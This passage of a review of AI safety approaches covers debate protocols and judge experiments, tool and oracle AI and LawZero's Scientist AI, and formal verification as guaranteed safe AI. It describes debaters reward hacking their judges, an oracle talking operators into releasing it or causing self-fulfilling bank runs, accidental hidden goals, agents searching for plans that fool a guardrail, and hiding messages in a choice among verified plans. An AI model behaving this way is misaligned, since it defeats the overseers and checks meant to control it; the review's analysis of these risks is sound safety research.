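Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) described a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion depends too much on a few of them, or he can pick one to contest. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her and most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over five levels of subclaims, Bob needs on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates to catch her, while the full tree would have more than nine billion branches at the bottom.

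In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question. But the guarantee covers the same stable arguments as before. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on those arguments if it treats human judgment only as a source of answers to questions. The original protocol fails on the obfuscated argument. Working through that argument on paper with the new protocol shows that the method has matured in theory.

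### What judges gained from debate

Experiments with judges mostly used simpler rules than the theory. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked judges questions about long passages they had not fully read. People who knew the passage wrote an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading the arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments. In the first study, extracts from the passage did help. These exchanges were too short to test the idea of narrowing a dispute step by step, but they gave little evidence that people can pick out the better argument.

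Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates in which judges could ask questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under *consultancy*, where a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong in half the cases. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind review, debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

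In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used stronger language models as debaters, again on passages that the judge could not read. A separate tool verified the debaters' quotations. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent for judges who saw neither the passage nor the arguments. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

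Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy, though consultancy may be an easy baseline because it forces the consultant to defend a false answer half the time. Debate also beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had a passage that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden passage.

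The increases of 28 percentage points in Khan's study therefore include the benefit of access to evidence, since a judge who hasn't seen the passage can improve just by reading a relevant quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

The new theoretical protocols didn't contribute to the improvement between 2022 and 2024, because these experiments didn't use them. Some of the improvement probably came from stronger debaters, since debate worked with skilled people but not with GPT-4, and more persuasive models helped judges more. Kenton's group also found that stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy, though only modestly. These gains come largely from better underlying models. Their size can't be reliably estimated from these studies, which also differed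 in the length of the debates, the judges and what the judges could see. A reliable estimate would require running the 2022 format with the 2024 models, and the 2024 format with the older ones.

### Tests on current models

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden information. Their judge saw a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's proposed solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judge from 0 to 100 on how well it recognized both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

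The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge also checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and five pairings are too few to tell whether the benefit came from these conditions or from capability. A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and removing the later rounds of rebuttal did not measurably change the results. The experiment therefore gives little support to the longer exchanges that the theory depends on.

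Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and the judges chose between two statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the gap of about 9 points between the groups' final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage than the difference between their changes.

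Weaker models benefited less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Groups of human judges did best when a weighted vote combined their answers, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges might be better than one, but none of the group methods significantly helped the model judges.

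Some researchers have also used debate for training, its original purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its judge to earn reward. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In theoretical work, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) found that even slightly unreliable feedback from the judge can make learning disproportionately inaccurate.

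### The gap between the theory and the experiments

Prover-estimator debate, the proposed fix for obfuscated arguments, has not yet been properly tested. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed experiments with language models as future work. The tests by Elasky's and Carro's groups, and the training study on reward hacking, used other formats, none of which had an estimator who gives probabilities while the prover chooses where to look. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether prover-estimator debate works.

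The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that Irving joined after leaving Google DeepMind, made debate part of a larger plan. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a company might argue that an AI system doing research would not sabotage its work. The argument has four conditions: the system has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. AISI presented this as a sketch with open problems. A proof about the protocol is mainly relevant to whether good debating implies honesty, and it assumes that people judge the final questions correctly.

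AISI's Alignment Project invites outside researchers to work on such problems, and it still lists theoretical questions that prover-estimator debate leaves open. One is whether similar guarantees are possible for methods that reason explicitly about the world using probabilities. Irving has since announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving the institute for family reasons and starting a nonprofit that will also work on alignment.

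Because the original and new protocols are both called debate, it is easy to commit the jingle fallacy and treat them as the same method. A critic might reject prover-estimator debate because of the 2022 studies, and a supporter might cite Khan's results in its favor, but neither set of results came from that protocol. A more informative experiment would test both protocols with the same models and questions. It should include false arguments with errors that neither debater can find, as well as correct but delicate arguments, which would show how many true answers the new protocol rejects.

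## Tool and oracle AI, returned as Scientist AI

A proposal older than debate was to build AI systems, called tools or oracles, that only answer questions or list options and leave every action to people. Interest faded after a series of objections, and AI companies went on to build agents, which plan and act toward goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues returned to the idea with a design called Scientist AI. It has a training plan, which the earlier proposals lacked, but Bengio and his colleagues do not appear to have published a test of a working version.

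### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his critique of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In a passage reprinted in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he called it far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, though it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize.

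According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation of which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool only shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that a programmer who can see the calculation can always choose to display the result. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that some of the complaints, including the one about tools, were incorrect, but that the institute had not answered them in clear writing.

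Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered a month later. He argued that a plan to cure a disease, unlike a driving route, may have more consequences than anyone could read through. The system would have to decide which consequences to show, so it would need to know what people care about, and meeting that need is much of what makes agents hard to build safely. If it made that decision by predicting how the reader would respond, it would already be acting on the reader. Some objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that some very powerful tools would be dangerous. Others asked how anyone knew that the useful tools were not all among the dangerous ones.

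Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a related idea that year in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle may have goals, so they considered ways to contain it, such as cutting its physical connections, restricting the questions and shaping its motives. A persuasive oracle might still talk its operators into releasing it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

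In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles and tools with "genies", which carry out one command at a time, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended aims. He thought oracles were the easiest to confine, though they would give great power to whoever asked the questions. He doubted that tools would stay passive once they had to search widely for solutions. He described an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A stronger search might find solutions that involve deceiving or controlling people, even if nobody had built an agent.

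### Why agents seemed likely to win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen expected agents to displace tools, partly because agents sell better. A person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so a program that advises a stock trader will lose to one that trades by itself within milliseconds.

Agents also learn better, because they can choose what to look at. A system that has to find a melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees can get within one degree in ten tests if it chooses each test temperature, because it can halve the remaining range every time. If the temperatures were random, it would need a thousand tests or more. Gwern applied the same reasoning to choices inside the system, such as what to compute next and when to stop.

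Another worry was that an oracle could make its own predictions come true. Imagine that an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10 percent, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 10 percent. If it publishes 99 percent, they panic and the true probability is 99 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected squared errors differ:

*0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01*

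An oracle rewarded for low error after publication would learn to cause the bank run.

Eric Drexler proposed a compromise, *comprehensive AI services*, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many systems would each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and some would develop new services. Together they could match a general agent's abilities without any one of them pursuing long-term goals across every field. Drexler dropped the ban on acting but kept Karnofsky's view that great ability does not require a single general agent.

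Language models then blurred the distinction between tools and agents. A model trained only to predict text is not trying to bring anything about. But Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that a model that samples likely text often behaves like an agent, because it imitates text people wrote in pursuit of their goals. Developers can strengthen this behavior with further training or by connecting the model to software that carries out its instructions. By 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, much as Gwern had predicted.

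### Training for explanation

In an earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio suggested limiting AI to systems that propose scientific theories and have no goals. The 2025 paper turned this into a research plan, and that June he launched LawZero (2025), a nonprofit in Montreal, to carry it out. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions of agents, and support research on building smarter AI safely.

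The system has two main parts. One proposes theories that might explain the data, and the other answers questions with probabilities. The 2025 paper calls them the world model and the inference machine. Their rough counterparts are the generator and the estimator in the overview of March 2026, and the Explainer and the Predictor in the formal safety paper that followed. All three papers describe answers that average over theories:

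*P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, data)*

For example, suppose the data give a 70 percent chance to a theory that a new drug harms 2 percent of patients, and a 30 percent chance to a theory that it harms half of them. Averaging over both theories, a patient's chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16 percent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would output 2 percent. Averaging therefore makes the system more cautious when a less likely theory predicts serious harm.

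The training data also differ from those of a language model. A step called *contextualization* rewrites most statements as records of who said what. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. The system infers separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, the system would learn more about the people who write them without necessarily concluding that the Earth is flat.

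Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no update may depend on what a prediction causes after someone uses it. This rules out both the usual reinforcement learning and choosing between versions of the system by how well their published forecasts turned out. Developers may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older work on containing a finished superintelligence with its own proposal, which is to train the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. The contrast holds for the oracles of 2012 but less well for Karnofsky's tool, which had no preferences either. But Karnofsky was thinking of software whose calculations a programmer can read, and nobody can read those of a large neural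 network. The rules about data and training are an attempt to produce a neural network that also lacks preferences.

### Predictions that affect the future

LawZero's researchers adapted a method from the oracle literature to address self-fulfilling predictions. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed hiding some of an oracle's answers from everyone and rewarding it only for the hidden ones, so that influencing readers would not increase its reward.

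Fornasiere and colleagues propose having the estimator predict what would happen if it gave each of several answers. In the bank example, the correct prediction is 10 percent if the published figure is 10 percent, and 99 percent if it is 99 percent. The estimator gains nothing by favoring either. Separate code then chooses which forecast to publish, using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm.

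This removes the reward for causing a bank run, but a choice between two futures still remains. A rule in readable code now makes that choice instead of the network, which is an improvement if the rule is good. The estimator also has to predict correctly what would follow from answers that nobody publishes, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### Goals that arise by accident

Even if nothing in training rewards an outcome, a network might develop a goal by accident. The 2026 safety paper tries to bound the probability of this. It considers networks with about the same training error and asks what share of them would be dangerous if their weights were random. If *R* is the largest such share at any level of error, and training multiplies the share by at most *C*, then

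*P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R*

If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 50, the probability would be at most one in 20,000. The inequality follows from the definitions in a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. Finding many dangerous networks would show that *R* is too large, but failing to find them would not prove that it is small.

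They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

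They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network's errors are often related. A predictor that mistakes one kind of manipulation for kindness may do so in every conversation, and the share of predictors with that blind spot could be close to 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity could disappear if the training error hardly penalizes dangerous errors.

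They have other reasons to expect hidden goals to be rare or easy to find. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that the system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a plan over many answers. The Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements that the Predictor checks one by one, so a goal that affects the reasoning should leave traces. The 2026 paper concedes that a network could still hold beliefs it never puts into words. If the assumptions hold, this design reduces Bostrom's worry about planning inside a powerful search but doesn't eliminate it.

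### What LawZero has built

The 2025 paper sets out a plan, and the March 2026 overview describes the work as under way, with each part still to be tested at increasing scales. The safety paper leaves the main empirical checks to future work and specifies what contextualization must achieve, but does not give a finished algorithm. The one experimental study among LawZero's listed papers found that ordinary language models can often detect when someone has disturbed their activations, but it did not test Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

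Scientist AI cannot yet count as a maturation of tool AI without a comparison on equal terms, but its training plan is new in substance, so it is more than repackaging. The announcement of LawZero's safety paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claimed "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". That claim is premature for a system without results, and it overlooks how old the aim is. The paper cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, but not Karnofsky, Gwern or Drexler.

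LawZero could test part of the design on a small scale by training one predictor on contextualized text and another on the same text unchanged, then comparing how often each treats a popular falsehood as true. If the two did equally well, contextualization would not be the enabling change.

Outside researchers have discussed the proposal mostly as a design. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes it as its example of safety by design, calling it the most holistic framework of that kind its authors know. They also warn that most such approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard recipe for training the best models. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on operation. (Bengio has also suggested that the approach could provide quantitative safety guarantees.)

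### Guarding agents that people build anyway

Gwern's point about learning still applies in part. A Scientist AI trained on fixed data does not seek out experiments, so if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages them instead of testing which is right. Bengio and colleagues answer that no agent is needed to design experiments, because people or simple code can use the system's probabilities to pick the test most likely to separate the theories. In the melting-point example, this would recover the ten-test search. But the system learns from the results only when it is trained again, so it may learn much more slowly than an agent that learns as it goes.

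Bengio largely agrees with Gwern about the commercial appeal of agents. He told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that companies were investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026). He therefore proposes using Scientist AI alongside agents as a guardrail that estimates the harm from each proposed action and blocks the risky ones. Customers could keep their agents, which makes the proposal easier to sell than Karnofsky's.

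In the formal version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 5 percent would multiply the odds by about five. A limit on single answers is not enough, because a hundred answers that each raised the odds by 3 percent could together raise them about nineteenfold. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car about to hit someone, so such cases need a different default.

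People also have to specify what counts as harm, which brings back Yudkowsky's objection. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their own definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That defense is weaker when the guardrail screens an agent, because an agent that searches hard for a plan the guardrail will accept puts this pressure on the definition. The safety paper does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

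In an interview reported by TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio also said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If Gwern is right that acting makes agents more intelligent, a system that never acts may have trouble keeping up. LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method on open models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training it at the scale of the most advanced systems.

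## Formal verification, returned as guaranteed safe AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In the 1960s and 1970s, many computer scientists hoped that proofs would replace much of software testing, but proofs took so much labor that most programmers never tried them. The idea returned in 2023 and 2024 as "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI. Supporters such as Yoshua Bengio expect language models to write most of the proofs.

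### Proving a three-line program

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

1. Set *s* = 0 and *i* = 0.
2. While *i* < *n*, repeat line 3.
3. Add 1 to *i*, then add *i* to *s*.

The program's specification requires *s* to equal *n(n + 1)/2* when the program stops, provided *n* is a non-negative whole number. Testing can confirm this only for the values someone has time to try, while a proof covers every non-negative whole number.

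The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches line 2. Here it is that *s = i(i + 1)/2* and *i* is at most *n*. It is true at the start, when *s* and *i* are both 0. If it is true before line 3 runs, that line raises *i* by 1 and adds the new *i* to *s*, which gives

*i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2*

This is the same formula for the new *i*. The program stops when *i* reaches *n*, and *s* is then *n(n + 1)/2*. The program must stop because *i* goes up by 1 each time.

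*The very idea of program verification* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in this way in the 1940s, and that Robert Floyd published the general method in 1967. *Program Verification* explains how to apply the method to longer programs. Someone attaches statements like the invariant to points in the program, and an analysis of every path between those points produces a list of formulas to prove. Computers could generate the list, but people had to find the invariants and most of the proofs.

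John McCarthy argued in the early 1960s that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of debugging them, and have a computer check the proofs. Tony Hoare published rules for reasoning about programs step by step in 1969, and the US Defense Department later spent many millions of dollars on verification.

### Trust in long proofs, and physical machines

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program proofs would never play the part that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. The paper argued that nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines of proof about a payroll program. Real programs also have complicated specifications and change constantly, and each change may require a new proof. The 1977 version called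 verification "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. He objected that they offered a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof against fixed rules, have since weakened the objection about readers. The kernel, the part that does the checking, can be small enough for experts to examine closely. People then need to trust the kernel and understand the statement it checked, but they don't have to read the proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems with the proof assistant Lean, because he wasn't completely sure of his argument. Volunteers finished the check in 2022.

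James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can cover an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program running on a physical machine. He concluded that completely reliable program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

The three-line program illustrates his point. The proof assumes numbers can grow without limit, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values only up to 2,147,483,647. For *n* = 65,536 the correct sum is 2,147,516,416, so the program gives a wrong answer even though the proof contains no mistake. A programmer can add the limit to the mathematical description and prove the program correct for smaller inputs. But that proof still assumes the memory works, and in 2014 researchers found that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighboring rows.

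*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) points out that people who verify a secure design usually assume that nobody can break its encryption. Every such assumption needs a justification, though not necessarily a proof. Fetzer was right that no proof covers the physical machine, which rules out claims of complete reliability. But an engineer's calculations for a bridge also describe a model rather than the physical structure, and they are still worth doing.

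### What it cost to verify an operating-system kernel

By the 1990s even supporters of formal verification expected less of it. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare admitted that he and others had been wrong to expect programmers to welcome formal methods. Chipmakers did adopt them, especially after a division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel about $475 million. Verification's later revival is therefore mainly in software.

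The best-known success of formal verification in software is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a computer can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The kernel had taken about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including about 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse.

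At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a ten-million-line program would take more than 12,000 person-years. This is probably too low, because proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, as Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates proofs for AI safety, blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. The seL4 figures suggest that cost alone would have kept most companies from using formal verification.

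The proofs were expensive but effective. In HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, including on a helicopter. The faults found in verified software tend to be in parts the proof does not cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools, or the unverified code that connected the systems to the rest of the computer.

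### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, but usually nobody can write its specification. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, for example that no slight change to a particular photograph will change its label.

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two units that replace negative values with zero. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network outputs their sum. The goal is to prove that the output stays below 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is *sound*, because the output never exceeds it, but it is too loose to prove the claim. Treating positive and negative *x* as separate cases proves it, because only one unit is active in each case and the output is therefore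 at most 1.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which splits a problem into cases only when necessary. They used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. These networks were about ten times larger than any earlier methods could handle.

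Neural network verification has matured since 2017. Developers of verification tools have held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2022 it included an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of the tests on that network allowed only one pixel to change. A newer tool, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate tighter bounds before it splits cases, and it has repeatedly beaten the successor to Reluplex on the same problems.

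Language models are still far too large for formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is much too large to verify usefully. He also warned against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had shown in 2020 that rounding errors can make a network fail on images for which a verifier had certified it as reliable.

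Ammann and Omohundro largely agree that nobody will soon prove much about a large model's weights. They want to check the model's proposed actions instead of verifying the model itself.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called building AI that provably meets human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches with three components:

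- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

For example, an AI might control the valve that fills a water tank 100 centimeters deep. According to the world model, the water rises by between 0 and 3 centimeters a minute while the valve is open. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 centimeters. If the level is 80 and the AI proposes opening the valve for five minutes, the verifier allows it, because the water would reach at most 95. It would reject seven minutes, because the water could reach 101.

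If the water rises at only 2 centimeters a minute that day, seven minutes would have been safe. Ammann accepts losses of this kind because a model can support a guarantee without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could happen. But if a flood raises the rate to 5 centimeters a minute, the approved five minutes bring the water to 105 centimeters and the tank overflows, even though the proof was correct.

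Dalrymple and colleagues handle this possibility with another number. If a plan is proven safe for *n* steps, and the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, then

*P(safe in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ*

With *ε* = 0.001, the plan is at least 90 percent likely to be safe over 100 steps, but this lower bound falls to 37 percent over 1,000 steps. The verifier cannot prove that *ε* is 0.001, so people have to estimate it from experience with the model.

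Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by rigor. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, and a model that experts have fully audited is level 3. Specifications go up to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write limited specifications for robots and aircraft controllers, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify.

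The word "guaranteed" suggests more than this definition requires. A guarantee can be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a correct limit as computing time increases but may be wrong whenever the computer stops. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied to a critic that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI called the name a misnomer because he sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

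### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds argued that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gave the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified its internal logic, but no proof covered the landing itself, or even the possibility that a transistor in the computer would fail.

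Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them explicitly. This is an advantage, because people can inspect and dispute written assumptions. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

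Proving that a program won't harm other systems is difficult even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's article imagined a program that sends an ordinary series of requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would have to describe the bugs of every system the program might contact. Omohundro's answer was to redesign important systems so that people can prove them resistant to attack. That could protect the redesigned systems, but not people or older systems.

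Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that would make DNA only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant a machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list. But their paper had also made the stronger claim that critics objected to, describing design software that would produce only what was provably safe for humans.

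Ammann proposed a test based on the fact that a virus must enter human cells to infect people. A checker could examine whether any of the virus's proteins can interact with a protein on a cell's surface in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. She acknowledges that the full system she has in mind is too hard for current technology.

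Some critics worry that an AI could hide a message in its choice among plans that all pass the check. With 1,024 acceptable plans, the choice could carry ten bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which carries at most one bit. But few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so she proposes a weaker alternative that limits how much information the choice can carry.

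Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She expects it to work for power grids, supply chains and software. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. He called the approach "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair because less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper, and newly funded projects had not had time to produce results.

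### Language models that write proofs

The most plausible *enabling change* is that language models can now write proofs for a computer to check. Language models make mistakes, but a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, so a model can fail many times and still be useful if one attempt passes. The interactive proofs behind debate also rely on a verifier to check claims from an untrusted prover.

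A common test is miniF2F, a set of competition and school mathematics problems translated into the languages of proof assistants. Ammann reported that the best success rate had risen from 26 to 63 percent in about a year. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9 percent in April 2025, and by that summer ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved nearly all the problems.

Proofs about programs are a more direct test. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, published a benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that leaves many proof steps to an automatic solver. In Lean, where they had to supply more of the proof themselves, they succeeded on 27 percent. On another set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen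 from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

Models have improved since then, so current rates are probably higher. However, most programs in such benchmarks are short. The parts of an operating system depend on one another, so proving one part often requires invariants that cover the rest. A good test would be to have language models verify seL4 again, without access to the published proof, and count the hours of human help they need. Comparing those hours with the known effort behind the original proof would show how much human work the models save.

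Making proofs easier to produce would help ordinary program verification as much as guaranteed safe AI. It would therefore improve the tools available to the old method without showing that the new framework works. The framework goes beyond ordinary program verification by adding a world model and a treatment of that model's uncertainty. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also proposes avoiding the world model by extracting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and verifying that code instead. Someone would still need to specify what the extracted code should do.

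### ARIA changes direction

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a British program that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has backed it with £59 million. ARIA (2024) planned work on tools for writing models and proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. The program aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in places such as power grids. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

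In November 2025 the program abandoned its plan to fund specialized AI systems and later moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and focused mainly on cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

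Her May 2026 plan drops timely international agreement about gatekeepers as a main goal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had also disproved the hope that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run the same model without one.

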